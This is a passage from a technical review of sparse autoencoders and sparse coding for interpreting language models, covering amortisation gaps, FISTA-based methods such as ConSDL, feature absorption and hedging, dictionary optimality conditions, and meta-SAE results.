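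*Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding* (Gregor and LeCun, 2010) kept the later steps but made them faster. The ISTA update has the form $\max(0, Wz + Bx - \theta)$, with $W = I - \eta D^\top D$ and $B = \eta D^\top$. The paper's method, LISTA, learns $W$, $B$ and the thresholds $\theta$ from data and runs a fixed number of steps as the layers of a network. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 10 to 20 layers match more than 100 ordinary iterations. The multistep encoder of iSAE-ME works in much the same way. However, $W$ is much larger than an ordinary encoder because it has an entry for every pair of latents. For a dictionary of 12,288 atoms, $W$ has about 151 million entries, while an ordinary encoder for 768-dimensional activations has about 9 million.

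### Why one linear map isn't enough

In the two-atom example, a one-step encoder could still recover the code exactly by using directions other than the atoms. The vector $(1, -0.75)$ has an inner product of 1 with $w_1$ and 0 with $w_2$, so its inner product with the input gives the strength of the first feature, regardless of the strength of the second. The vector $(0, 1.25)$ does the same for the second feature.

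Superposition removes this escape. Suppose five features have directions in a four-dimensional space, any four of them linearly independent, and every pair of features sometimes occurs together. The spark is 5, so every code with two active latents is the unique sparsest one. Let the encoder compute latent 1 as $e^\top x + b$ whenever it is active, as ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU all do. When features 1 and 2 are active, the latent must satisfy

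$$a_1\, e^\top f_1 + a_2\, e^\top f_2 + b = a_1$$

for all strengths, so $e^\top f_1 = 1$, $e^\top f_2 = 0$ and $b = 0$. By the same reasoning, $e$ must be perpendicular to $f_3$, $f_4$ and $f_5$. But $f_2$ to $f_5$ span the whole space, so only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them, and that contradicts $e^\top f_1 = 1$. The right code exists and is unique, but no encoder of this kind can compute it for every input. In 768 dimensions, the problem affects any feature that sometimes occurs with 768 others whose directions are independent.

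In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) state a general theorem that an SAE whose encoder is a linear map followed by a nonlinearity must have a non-zero amortisation gap. They assume that there are more sparse sources than observed dimensions, and that the codes are sparse enough for compressed sensing to recover them uniquely, up to sign.

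The theorem doesn't give the size of the gap, and an encoder with slightly wrong strengths could still choose the right support. O'Neill and colleagues therefore ran experiments in which the learner was given the true codes, the true dictionary or neither. Choi and colleagues report that optimising the codes for a fixed dictionary substantially improved recovery in that work.

### New combinations of familiar features

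A single linear map may work well on the combinations of features in its training data and fail on others. For example, three features might have directions $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ that lie 120 degrees apart in a plane. In the training data, feature 2 always occurs with either feature 1 or feature 3, but features 1 and 3 never occur together. A linear probe is trained on this data to classify whether $a_1$ exceeds 0.5.

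The probe can use a vector $e$ with $e^\top f_1 = 1$ and $e^\top f_2 = 0$. Since the three directions sum to zero, $e^\top f_3 = -1$. The probe outputs exactly $a_1$ on the first kind of training pair and a negative number on the second, so it classifies every training pair correctly. When features 1 and 3 occur together, with strengths 0.8 and 0.6, it outputs 0.2 and gives a false negative. The true code is the only non-negative code with at most two active latents that reconstructs this activation, so searching for a code separately for each input could still give the right answer.

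Barin-Pacela and colleagues distinguish between features that are linearly represented and features that are linearly accessible. Using a bound by Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), they estimate that a million features with 100 active at once need about 920 dimensions for nonlinear recovery but about 20,000 for linear recovery. Both figures leave out the unknown constants in the bounds, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

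Their main experiment tests such new combinations. On any one input, most variables were inactive, and the rest had strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1. A random matrix mixed the variables into fewer dimensions. In training, whenever the first variable was active, the other active variables came from one half of the remaining set. In the test data, they came from the other half. A classifier then used each method's codes to predict whether the first variable exceeded 0.5.

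The team compared SAEs with FISTA, a version of ISTA that uses momentum to converge faster. Given the true dictionary, FISTA had an MCC of at least 0.95 on familiar combinations at every size from 50 to 10,000 variables, and its accuracy on new combinations was about 0.97. The activations therefore contained the information needed to recover the variables, even in new combinations.

The results for DL-FISTA, a version of FISTA that also learns the dictionary, depended on the number of variables. With up to 500 variables, its accuracy on new combinations was 0.92, compared with 0.83 for a linear probe. With 10,000 variables, its MCC fell to about 0.3.

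The SAEs still recovered the variables poorly when given more training data. With 100 variables in 47 dimensions and ten active at a time, DL-FISTA's MCC rose from about 0.5 with 100 training samples to 0.98 with 1,000. The ReLU and TopK SAEs levelled off between 0.35 and 0.45, even with 100,000 samples, and the JumpReLU SAE's MCC fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1 as the data increased.

### Is the encoder or the dictionary to blame?

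A poor code can come from a poor encoder or from wrong atoms. To separate these causes, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each trained SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. MCC hardly improved, staying roughly between 0.15 and 0.4, while DL-FISTA, which used its own dictionary, reached between 0.75 and 0.95. They concluded that the dictionary is the bottleneck.

Large problems provide good evidence for this. With 5,000 variables, neither the SAEs nor DL-FISTA learned the right directions. The TopK SAE activated the correct number of latents, about ten, but only 3% of them matched variables that were active.

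It is less convincing in small ones. With 100 variables, the TopK SAE's atoms had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true directions. FISTA reached an MCC of 0.87 on new combinations with this dictionary, whereas the SAE's own codes stayed below 0.5 in the sample-size experiment, even on familiar combinations. The encoder must have been responsible for much of the error here. Barin-Pacela and colleagues mention TopK as an exception and describe the encoder as the bottleneck in their experiment varying the number of dimensions.

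Choi and colleagues ran the same kind of test over a wider range. They trained SAEs on synthetic activations, froze the dictionaries and recomputed the codes with 50 steps of FISTA. The table gives results for equally common features. DCS and MCC here measure recovery of the true atoms and codes.

| SAE | True features | DCS | MCC, own encoder | MCC, FISTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,072 | 0.983 | 0.833 | 0.975 |
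| ReLU | 6,144 | 0.970 | 0.780 | 0.962 |
| ReLU | 9,216 | 0.777 | 0.555 | 0.672 |
| ReLU | 12,288 | 0.367 | 0.157 | 0.168 |
| TopK | 3,072 | 0.982 | 0.862 | 0.947 |
| TopK | 6,144 | 0.810 | 0.611 | 0.669 |
| TopK | 9,216 | 0.227 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| TopK | 12,288 | 0.181 | 0.023 | 0.023 |

When the dictionary was nearly correct, most of the remaining error came from the encoder, and FISTA removed much of it. Better codes made almost no difference when the dictionary was bad, which reconciles the two studies, since most of the dictionaries that Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested were bad. The results also give another reason to distrust reconstruction as a test, because the TopK SAE with 12,288 features explained 40% of the variance in the activations with hardly any correct atoms.

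Swapping the encoder after training can't show whether amortisation made the learned dictionary worse. Each atom's training updates depend on the codes, so an encoder that keeps activating the wrong atoms will also push them in the wrong directions. Testing this requires training the dictionary without the encoder.

On real activations, DL-FISTA did slightly better than both a TopK SAE and probes on the raw activations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained classifiers on codes from Gemma-2-2B for eight text-classification tasks. Mean accuracy was 95.8% for DL-FISTA, 94.6% for the TopK SAE and 95.6% for the probes. On Pythia-70M, where the dictionaries were trained on only 50,000 tokens, the figures were 92.4%, 92.2% and 92.2%. None of the tasks held out combinations of concepts, because no public benchmark for language models does so. The advantage the theory predicts for new combinations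 therefore remains untested on real text.

### What the reconstruction loss selects

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, study the SAE's optimum directly. Write the activation as $x = Fa$, where the columns of $F$ are the true directions and $a$ holds their strengths. Their SAE has no bias and no L1 penalty, and it uses one matrix for both encoding and decoding. They assume that directions sharing the same dimensions form opposite pairs or regular polygons, as in earlier toy models of superposition. Their closed-form solution is that $F^\top$ is then an optimal encoder, up to reordering and unused latents, which gives the code

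$$z = \sigma(F^\top F a)$$

The atoms are correct at this solution, but the codes usually aren't. Cui and colleagues illustrate two kinds of error:

- *Feature shrinking.* One feature has its own dimension and a strength of 0.5. Two others point in opposite directions along a second dimension, with strengths 1.0 and 0.8. The code is $(0.5, 0.2, 0)$, so the strongest feature now looks weaker than the first.
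- *Feature vanishing.* Three features lie 120 degrees apart, with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The code is $(0.3, 0, 0)$, so two of them disappear.

The encoder causes only part of this information loss. In the first example, the activation contains only the difference between the opposing features, $1.0 - 0.8 = 0.2$. Strengths of 5.0 and 4.8 would give the same activation, so no method could recover the original strengths. In the second example, the activation also equals 0.4 times the first direction plus 0.2 times the second. A search for the sparsest code would find that combination and preserve the order of the two strongest features, whereas the one-step encoder finds only the first. The rest of the information was lost before the activation reached the SAE.

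Cui and colleagues also prove that recovery succeeds under extreme sparsity. Let $S$ be the probability that a feature is inactive. As $S$ approaches 1, almost every non-zero activation contains a single feature. If no two feature directions have a positive inner product, ReLU sets every other latent to zero and the code is exact. They add that the solution is unique when the SAE has as many latents as there are features.

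These conditions are very far from those assumed for language models. The theorem requires the expected number of active features to be small, not just each feature's probability of being active. In the simulations by Choi and colleagues, each of 3,072 features is inactive about 98% of the time, but about 60 are still active on a typical input. The condition on inner products is also restrictive, because at most $2d$ directions in a $d$-dimensional space can satisfy it, which limits a 768-dimensional space to 1,536 features.

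Without a sparsity penalty, ReLU SAEs have a further problem. Since $\text{ReLU}(t) - \text{ReLU}(-t) = t$, an SAE with atoms along the positive and negative axes reconstructs every activation exactly, whatever the true directions are. Four such latents in a plane would achieve zero loss on the three features 120 degrees apart, while $F^\top$ leaves an error whenever two of the features are active together. This contradicts the closed-form theorem as stated, which allows extra latents. The uniqueness theorem has a similar problem. If the four true directions are the positive and negative axes, rotating all four atoms by 45 degrees also gives zero loss. The rotated atoms need two active latents for inputs that contain one feature, so a limit of one active latent would exclude them, but the reconstruction loss alone doesn't.

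Cui and colleagues propose weighting the reconstruction error as a remedy. Because the decoder is $F$ at the closed-form solution, an error $r = a - z$ in the code produces an error $Fr$ in the reconstruction. The SAE's loss is therefore $\|Fr\|^2$, but we want to reduce $\|r\|^2$. They multiply the error in each dimension of the activation by a weight, which is close to 1 for dimensions that respond to one feature and smaller for those that mix several. Since they can't observe the mixing in a real model, they use variance or semantic consistency as a proxy. They report that the weighted SAE was significantly more interpretable on pretrained language and vision models.

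Weighting can't restore strengths that have cancelled out. In the shrinking example, $r = (0, 0.8, 0.8)$, so $\|r\|^2$ is 1.28 but $Fr$ is zero, and it remains zero under any weights. The method also needs some dimensions to be less mixed than others, which is plausible for neurons but not for the axes of the residual stream.

The activation function also restricts what an SAE can find. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues describe this in *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) as a duality between SAEs and the geometry of concepts. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. Suppose a model represents temperature along one direction, with "warm" between 1 and 2 and "hot" above 2. A single latent can be active for everything above 1 or everything above 2, but not for "warm" alone.

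TopK keeps the k largest projections instead of comparing each one with a fixed threshold. Without encoder biases, multiplying an activation by 3 triples every projection and leaves their order unchanged, so the support stays the same. The supports of such an SAE can distinguish concepts that differ in angle, but not concepts that differ only in distance from the origin. If an SAE has no latent for a concept, the reason may therefore be that its encoder has the wrong kind of boundary for that concept.

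### Training without an encoder

As Choi and colleagues summarise it, *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders* (Sun, Wang and Hu, 2026) connects the one-step encoder's amortised inference not only to inaccurate codes but also to dead atoms, splitting (several latents dividing up one concept) and absorption (a specific latent taking over some of a general latent's cases). The encoder can leave atoms dead because the reconstruction loss can't improve an atom that the encoder never selects.

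Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), the method that Choi and colleagues propose in *Beyond SAEs*, removes the encoder altogether. Each training step has three parts:

1. With the dictionary fixed, run FISTA on each activation to find a non-negative code with an L1 penalty.
2. Keep the support and refit the strengths without the penalty. In the two-atom example, this would raise the final value from 0.9 to 1.
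3. With the codes fixed, update the dictionary to reduce the reconstruction error and a penalty on similar atoms.

The penalty applies only to atoms that are active on the same input. For each active atom $j$ on input $i$, let $s_{ij}$ be its cosine similarity with the most similar other active atom. In its simple form, the penalty is the average of

$$(s_{ij} - \mu)^2$$

over the cases where $s_{ij}$ exceeds a margin $\mu$. Two similar atoms that never occur together incur no penalty.

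Choi and colleagues tested ConSDL in 16 synthetic settings, combining four dictionary sizes with four degrees of imbalance in feature frequency. In the hardest setting, a feature's frequency was roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the rarest of 12,288 features appeared in about 490 of the million training examples. Conventional SAEs did well with small dictionaries and balanced frequencies, but got much worse as the dictionaries grew or the frequencies became less balanced. ConSDL recovered both atoms and codes almost perfectly in all 16 settings. This is good evidence that amortised training, and not just a lack of information in the data, caused many of the SAEs' failures.

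The synthetic data also favoured sparse coding because the true directions were random, so few were similar, and features occurred independently. A penalty that separates similar atoms does no harm under these conditions, but on a language model it risks moving atoms away from the true directions, as the iSAE penalty does.

An ablation on Pythia-160M shows that removing the encoder isn't enough by itself. The dictionaries had 12,288 atoms and 108 to 133 active latents per token. DCS and MCC here compare training runs with different seeds.

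| Version | Variance explained | DCS | MCC | Duplicate atoms | Dead atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding only | 69% | 0.29 | 0.17 | 2,144 | 9,767 |
| With refitting | 92% | 0.84 | 0.73 | 3,191 | 0 |
| With penalty | 72% | 0.30 | 0.16 | 239 | 8,652 |
| With both | 93% | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |

Plain sparse coding left about 80% of the atoms dead, so a one-step encoder can't be the only cause of dead atoms. With refitting, no atoms were dead, probably in part because strengths were no longer shrunk, which allowed the same sparsity with a much smaller L1 penalty. Adding a penalty on similar atoms slightly lowered the agreement scores, but duplicates had inflated the scores without it. When Choi and colleagues removed near-duplicates from the version with refitting alone, its DCS fell from 0.84 to 0.79.

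### Results on real models

Choi and colleagues compared ConSDL with six SAE designs on two image models and two language models. They used three dictionary sizes and three levels of sparsity for each. Averaged over everything, ConSDL had a DCS of 0.84 and an MCC of 0.78 between seeds, which were 17.6% and 35.9% above the average of the six SAEs. The average includes some weak competitors, so the best SAE on each measure is a harder test:

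| Model | ConSDL, DCS | Change from best SAE | ConSDL, MCC | Change from best SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (images) | 0.78 | +4.8% | 0.73 | +16.8% |
| DINOv2 (images) | 0.84 | +1.6% | 0.78 | +14.1% |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.88 | +2.3% | 0.82 | +9.6% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.85 | −0.8% | 0.77 | +1.1% |

No single SAE was best on both measures, which favours ConSDL. MP-SAE nearly matched ConSDL's DCS overall but had an MCC of only 0.49. It adds atoms to the code one at a time and never revises a strength after setting it. If two atoms have a cosine similarity of 0.6 and true strengths of 1 and 0.5, MP-SAE gives the first a strength of 1.3 and the second 0.32. Such errors may partly explain its low MCC. Still, on Pythia, an ordinary ReLU SAE had an MCC of 0.76 between seeds, almost as high as ConSDL's.

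Choi and colleagues left DL-FISTA, ConSDL's closest relative, out of the comparison because they couldn't get stable results from it. In their tests on Pythia, iSAE scored well below TopK for agreement between codes, at 0.43 against 0.69. Nelson and colleagues found more agreement for iSAE than for TopK on the same model, but they measured shared supports and used a different layer and dictionary size.

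Better agreement didn't lead to better concept detection on text. Across 113 classification tasks on Pythia, probes using five latents scored 0.78 for ConSDL and 0.80 for TopK, where 0.5 is chance. With one latent, ConSDL scored 0.73 and TopK 0.72. On images, using CLIP and a different measure, ConSDL did somewhat better with one latent, scoring 0.52 against 0.46 for TopK.

ConSDL also tends to represent concepts in finer detail as its dictionary grows. On CLIP, one atom for golden retrievers in a small dictionary corresponded to six in a larger one, for properties such as fur, tails and muzzles. Across the four models, between 45% and 55% of the consistent atoms in the small dictionary had at least two counterparts in the large one, compared with 12% to 37% for ReLU SAEs. Choi and colleagues regard this as finding more detailed concepts, but it could equally count as splitting. Agreement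 between seeds can't show which level of detail the model uses.

### The cost of optimising each code

FISTA is expensive because every iteration compares the activation with the whole dictionary again. ConSDL uses 30 iterations and, in the timing tests, five more for refitting. Choi and colleagues measured the time per token on an H100 graphics processor, leaving out the language model itself. For Pythia-160M with 12,288 atoms, the results in microseconds were:

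| Method | Computing a code | Training |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.14 | 0.97 |
| TopK SAE | 0.37 | 1.05 |
| MP-SAE | 31.06 | 7.14 |
| ConSDL | 8.22 | 10.45 |

ConSDL takes about ten times as long to train as an ordinary SAE and 20 to 60 times as long to compute a code. Training on the experiment's 500 million tokens takes about an hour and a half instead of eight minutes. This is practical for a small model, but the computation required grows in proportion to both the number of dimensions and the number of atoms. Choi and colleagues haven't tested models with billions of parameters or much larger dictionaries, so they can't yet say whether the gains in agreement persist at those sizes.

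To save computation, Barin-Pacela and colleagues suggest training an ordinary SAE and using FISTA only to compute the codes to be interpreted. The re-optimisation table shows that this works well if the dictionary is already close to correct. Another option is to drop the encoder and continue training the SAE's dictionary. In their simulations with 100 variables, a TopK dictionary improved from an MCC of 0.87 to 0.94 within five rounds, whereas a random starting dictionary needed about 50. With 5,000 variables or more, neither starting point led to a good dictionary.

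## Hierarchical and correlated features

Optimising every code removes the encoder's errors, but it doesn't help if the wrong atoms give a lower loss than the right ones. This can happen when features depend on each other, even with unlimited data and no superposition.

### Why the parent's latent goes silent

Let $f_1$ (dog) and $f_2$ (labrador) be perpendicular unit vectors. Every labrador is a dog, so the child $f_2$ occurs only together with its parent $f_1$. If each feature has strength 1 whenever it is present, the only non-zero activations are $f_1$ and $f_1 + f_2$. Two dictionaries reconstruct both of them exactly:

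| Activation | True atoms $f_1$ and $f_2$ | Atoms $f_1$ and $(f_1+f_2)/\sqrt2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | One active latent, L1 of 1 | One active latent, L1 of 1 |
| $f_1 + f_2$ | Two active latents, L1 of 2 | One active latent, L1 of 1.41 |

The second dictionary is sparser by either measure, so the training loss favours it. Its first latent looks like a dog latent but doesn't activate on labradors, because the labrador atom already contains the dog direction. This effect is called absorption. An ordinary encoder can compute the absorbed code exactly, by projecting onto $f_1 - f_2$ for the first latent and $\sqrt2 f_2$ for the second. A one-step encoder may make absorption worse, but the loss alone is enough to cause it. ConSDL's penalty on similar atoms wouldn't prevent it, because the two atoms are never active together, even though their cosine similarity is 0.71.

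The true dictionary isn't even a local optimum. If we tilt the child's atom slightly, to $(f_2 + \delta f_1)/\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, the code for $f_1 + f_2$ has an L1 norm of

$$(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$$

which falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1. The reconstruction stays perfect throughout, so nothing stops gradient descent from moving all the way to full absorption. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, prove essentially this result. Their proof lets the child's atom grow longer than 1, so the L1 norm falls from 2 to 1, which exaggerates the saving.

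SAEs with four latents, trained on four perpendicular features, recovered all four when the features were independent. When one feature (the child) occurred only with another (the parent), the SAE absorbed the parent into the child's atom but still recovered the two independent features.

Absorption can also be partial. In a test where the parent's strength varied, the parent's latent was 0.22 when both features had strength 1, and 0 when the parent's strength dropped to 0.75. These values fit a child atom pointing along $0.78f_1 + f_2$, with the parent's latent supplying the rest of $f_1$. In another test, where the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, the parent's latent was 0.67 when the child was present and 1 when it wasn't.

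A rough calculation shows why occasional exceptions limit absorption without preventing it. Suppose the child occurs with the parent on a share $p$ of inputs and alone on a share $q$, and ignore the bias. Tilting the child's atom toward the parent by a small amount $\delta$ reduces the L1 penalty by about $\lambda p\delta$, but adds about $q\delta^2$ to the squared error because the atom reconstructs some of the parent even when the parent is absent. The loss is lowest at a tilt of about $\lambda p/(2q)$, which is tiny when the child often occurs alone and grows as those exceptions become rare.

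### The letter S and the word "short"

To look for absorption in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues used the first letter of a word as the parent concept because it can be labeled reliably. They prompted Gemma-2-2B with a list of words and their first letters, followed by a final word whose first letter the model had to supply. They then compared linear probes on that final word's activation with the latents of Gemma Scope SAEs, which had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

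No SAE matched the probes at identifying words' first letters. First-letter latents in very sparse SAEs tended to be right when active but missed many words, while those in less sparse SAEs tended to detect more of the words but were wrong more often.

One latent in layer 3 looked like a good detector for "starts with S", with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.81. But it did not activate on the word "short", where a latent for variants of "short" activated instead. The "short" latent's atom had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the first latent's. However, the "short" latent activated about five times as strongly on "short" as the first latent did on other words, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction.

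Chanin and colleagues then tested whether the model used this contribution. Setting the "short" latent to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than removing any other latent did. This effect disappeared when they removed the S direction from the latent's atom before setting the latent to zero. These results are much stronger evidence than a missing activation alone, because they show that the information was still there and that the model relied on it.

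To measure how common this was, they looked for words that the probe classified correctly but that all the SAE's main latents for the letter missed. They counted a case as absorption if one other latent had by far the largest effect on the answer and its atom pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones and some they had trained on two other language models. The rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs.

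This measure probably underestimates absorption, as Chanin and colleagues point out, because it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents share the parent's direction. It also doesn't work beyond layer 17, because by then attention has copied the letter information to a later token. The thresholds came from inspecting examples by hand, so the differences between SAEs are more informative than the exact rates.

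Ordinary splitting of a concept does not cause this problem. In another SAE, one latent responded to words starting with a capital L and another to words starting with a lowercase l, and someone who finds both can combine them. With absorption, the exceptions are scattered among latents for particular words and are much harder to find. An auditor could therefore find a latent for deception, check that its top examples are correct, and still miss the kinds of deception for which the SAE has a more specific latent.

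The absorbed dictionary is a better compressed description of the data, and one could argue that a labrador atom should include the dog direction because labradors are dogs. But we would be wrong to label the other latent "dog" and treat its inactivity as evidence that no dog is present.

### Hedging when there are too few latents

Absorption gets worse as SAEs get wider, but Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that an SAE with too few latents mixes correlated features together, an error they call hedging.

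Suppose $f_1$ occurs alone on 30% of inputs and with $f_2$ on 10%, and the SAE has only one latent, which uses the same direction for encoding and decoding. If that direction is $f_1$, the SAE reconstructs the first group perfectly and leaves a squared error of 1 on the second, for an average of 0.10 over all inputs. If the direction is $0.96f_1 + 0.29f_2$, the errors are 0.08 and 0.45, for an average of 0.07. Minimising reconstruction error alone therefore produces a mixture of the two features. A sparsity penalty does little to prevent this, because including the child feature $f_2$ doesn't make the latent active on any more inputs.

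A strict hierarchy isn't necessary for hedging. In simulations with one latent and two features, the effect depended on how the features occurred together:

- With independent features, the latent learned the first one correctly. The decoder bias included the second feature at its average strength.
- With positively correlated features, the latent mixed them when the L1 penalty was weak, but not when it was strong.
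- With negatively correlated features, the latent included the second feature with a negative sign, and a stronger penalty didn't help.

In both correlated cases, an SAE with two latents recovered the true features, so ordinary correlation is mainly a problem when the SAE has too few latents. But language-model SAEs probably have too few, since even very wide ones appear to miss features.

To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents, added 64 latents to each, and continued training. They also continued training each original SAE on the same data without the extra latents. If an old atom contained part of a missing feature, adding a latent for that feature should remove that part from the atom. So they measured how far the old atoms moved within the space spanned by the new ones, and subtracted the movement within the space spanned by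 random directions.

Measured hedging was far higher in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still above zero with 65,536. In one example, a single added latent learned to respond to links to style sheets in web pages. The old atom that changed most in the new atom's direction belonged to a latent for the HTML attribute "rel", which such links use. The theory predicts that this kind of parent would change.

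However, random directions may be too weak a control. New atoms probably lie where activations vary most, and ordinary differences between two training runs may be concentrated there too. Some of the measured hedging could therefore come from such differences, although they wouldn't easily explain the "rel" example.

Correlated factors had already caused similar problems in image models. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data*, found that the latents learned by disentanglement methods reproduced correlations between factors. Paired examples or a few labels could correct this.

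Pairs can also help when features form a hierarchy. The difference between a labrador's activation and another dog's is $f_2$, which takes one latent with the true atoms but two with the absorbed ones. But the difference between a labrador and an input with no dog is $f_1 + f_2$, which the absorbed atoms represent more sparsely. To favor the true atoms, an SAE trained on differences would therefore need more pairs that change only the child than pairs that change both.

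### What an optimal dictionary has to satisfy

Absorption and splitting both follow from a more general condition. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) studies the best possible dictionary and codes under an L1 penalty, without an encoder. Latents can't be negative, and atoms have unit length. The analysis doesn't assume that sparse features generated the data, so it applies even if the usual model of activations is wrong.

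The condition concerns what the other latents do while a given latent is off. With two atoms, let $c$ be their cosine similarity and $\bar z_2$ the mean of the second latent over all inputs. At a local optimum,

$$\min_{z_1 = 0} \frac{z_2}{\bar z_2} \;\le\; 1 - c \;\le\; \max_{z_1 = 0} \frac{z_2}{\bar z_2}$$

and the same must hold with the latents swapped. In words, the second latent has to vary widely enough on inputs where the first is off. How widely depends on the angle between the atoms. With more atoms, some weighted average of the inputs where a latent is off has to satisfy $z_j/\bar z_j = 1 - c_j$ for every other latent $j$ at once, where $c_j$ is the cosine similarity between the two atoms.

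Independent sparse features easily satisfy the condition. If the second latent is active at constant strength on 10% of inputs, $z_2/\bar z_2$ is either 0 or 10, while $1-c$ always lies between 0 and 2. Correlated features can also satisfy it if each sometimes takes its extreme values without the other doing so. Dorrell relates this to range independence, an idea that Roth and colleagues (2023) had used to disentangle correlated factors.

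Hierarchical features fail the condition. The labrador latent is always zero when the dog latent is off, so the condition requires $1 - c = 0$, which would make the two atoms identical. An optimal dictionary therefore can't have separate latents for dogs and labradors if the dog latent is active on every dog.

Splitting solves this by replacing the "dog" latent with one latent per breed, while absorption limits the "dog" latent to dogs with no latent of their own. Dorrell therefore describes absorption as splitting with a category for everything left over. Both make the latents mutually exclusive, so the condition is easy to satisfy.

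A related condition applies when the dictionary leaves out a feature. If a dictionary has a dog atom but no labrador atom, the dog atom has to include some of the labrador direction, even when the two directions are perpendicular. This is another example of hedging, and it can be derived from optimality without simulation.

### Passing the test on familiar data

Dorrell checked the condition on a public SAE with 24,576 latents, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. About 3,700 latents were active on more than 0.5% of tokens, and none of their approximately 14 million ordered pairs violated the condition on text like the SAE's training data. A smaller search through groups of up to 100 latents also found no violations.

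The SAE did less well on activations it wasn't trained on. When Dorrell applied it to other layers, he found 146 violating pairs at layer 4, 22 at layer 6, none at layers 7 and 9, and 3 at layer 10. Layer 10 had so few even though the SAE failed to reconstruct it, so the number of violations isn't a reliable measure of how badly an SAE fits. There were no violating pairs on English Wikipedia, but there were some on German and French Wikipedia and on computer code.

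On the unfamiliar data, some latents became active almost everywhere. For example, one parent latent that had responded to foreign words in English text was active so often on French Wikipedia that a latent for grammatical words such as "as" and "like" was active only alongside it. On the original data, child latents like this one were nearly always active without the parent, so the hierarchy was new. Anyone who uses an SAE trained on English web text to explain a model's behaviour on code could mistake such a pattern for structure in the language model.

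Failing the pairwise test is more informative than passing it, because a single token on which the child is active without the parent can be enough to pass. More importantly, the test would reject a correct dictionary of hierarchical features and accept an absorbed one. The result on familiar data is therefore good evidence that the SAE is close to optimal for its objective, but little evidence that the atoms are true features.

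### Wider dictionaries and finer units

Dorrell's analysis of very wide dictionaries suggests that the objective doesn't favour a width that balances absorption against hedging. Whenever an activation uses two different atoms, a new atom pointing in the activation's direction can reconstruct it just as well with a lower L1 norm. For example, three perpendicular features of strength 1 have an L1 norm of 3 when each has its own atom, but about 1.73 when a single atom combines them.

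With enough atoms, the best dictionary reconstructs each activation with at most one atom. Activations share an atom only if they lie in the same direction from the decoder bias. Activations close enough to the bias use no atom, because the sparsity penalty for using one would exceed the reconstruction error from using none.

If the data vary along a single line, two opposite atoms are enough, and one is enough if the variable is at its minimum more than half the time. This may explain why SAEs often learn opposite pairs for features that are active on many tokens. But real activations point in a huge number of directions, so splitting could continue far beyond any practical dictionary size.

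In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested how dictionaries of different sizes relate. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They trained eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents on GPT-2 Small and also used two Gemma Scope SAEs.

Their first method, SAE stitching, inserts latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. A latent that improves reconstruction adds something the smaller SAE lacked, while one that worsens it duplicates information already there and should replace the latents that carry it. Testing every combination would take too long, so they mostly classified latents by how closely their atoms matched those in the smaller SAE.

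Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no close match in the SAE with 768. One of the 657 responded to the phrase "make sure". On inputs where that latent was active, error rose by 0.59 in the smaller SAE and by 0.29 in the larger one. The smaller SAE was therefore missing information, not just describing it more coarsely. Adding new latents and swapping related ones made it possible to move step by step from 768 latents to 12,288, and reconstruction improved on average at each stage.

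Some latents in the larger SAEs each matched several latents in the smaller ones, which suggests that they combine features. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, needs two active latents to represent a coloured shape. An SAE with nine latents, one for each combination, needs only one. This is true even if colour and shape are independent, so a wide SAE may combine features that have no hierarchy or correlation.

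To look for such combinations, they trained a second SAE, or meta-SAE, with 2,304 latents on the 49,152 atoms of one of the GPT-2 SAEs. About four meta-SAE latents were active per atom. The atom for Albert Einstein broke down into parts related to science, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. In a test of 1,000 latents from the original SAE, a language model received descriptions of each latent's parts and chose the matching latent from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

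The parts that the meta-SAE found closely resembled atoms from an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents. Replacing them with those atoms and retraining the encoder made the meta-SAE only slightly less accurate. This is good evidence that larger dictionaries often recombine the units of smaller ones.

The meta-SAE result is weaker evidence that the smaller units are more fundamental. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the atoms. It also favours sparse descriptions, so it could break a true feature into parts just because the feature's direction lies near related ones. If GPT-2 does have a feature for Einstein, we would expect its direction to point partly towards those for science and Germany. The multiple-choice test was also fairly easy because the alternatives were random.

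Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and recommend trying several dictionary sizes for each task. This is sensible for researchers who can measure success on the task, but less helpful for those who want to know what the language model represents, because the dictionary that works best for classification need not match the model's own units.

### Do Matryoshka SAEs solve the problem?

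Bussmann and colleagues (2025) designed the Matryoshka SAE to counter absorption. It orders the latents and requires each of several nested groups, such as the first 128 and the first 512, to reconstruct the activation on its own. The training loss is the sum of the losses for these groups.

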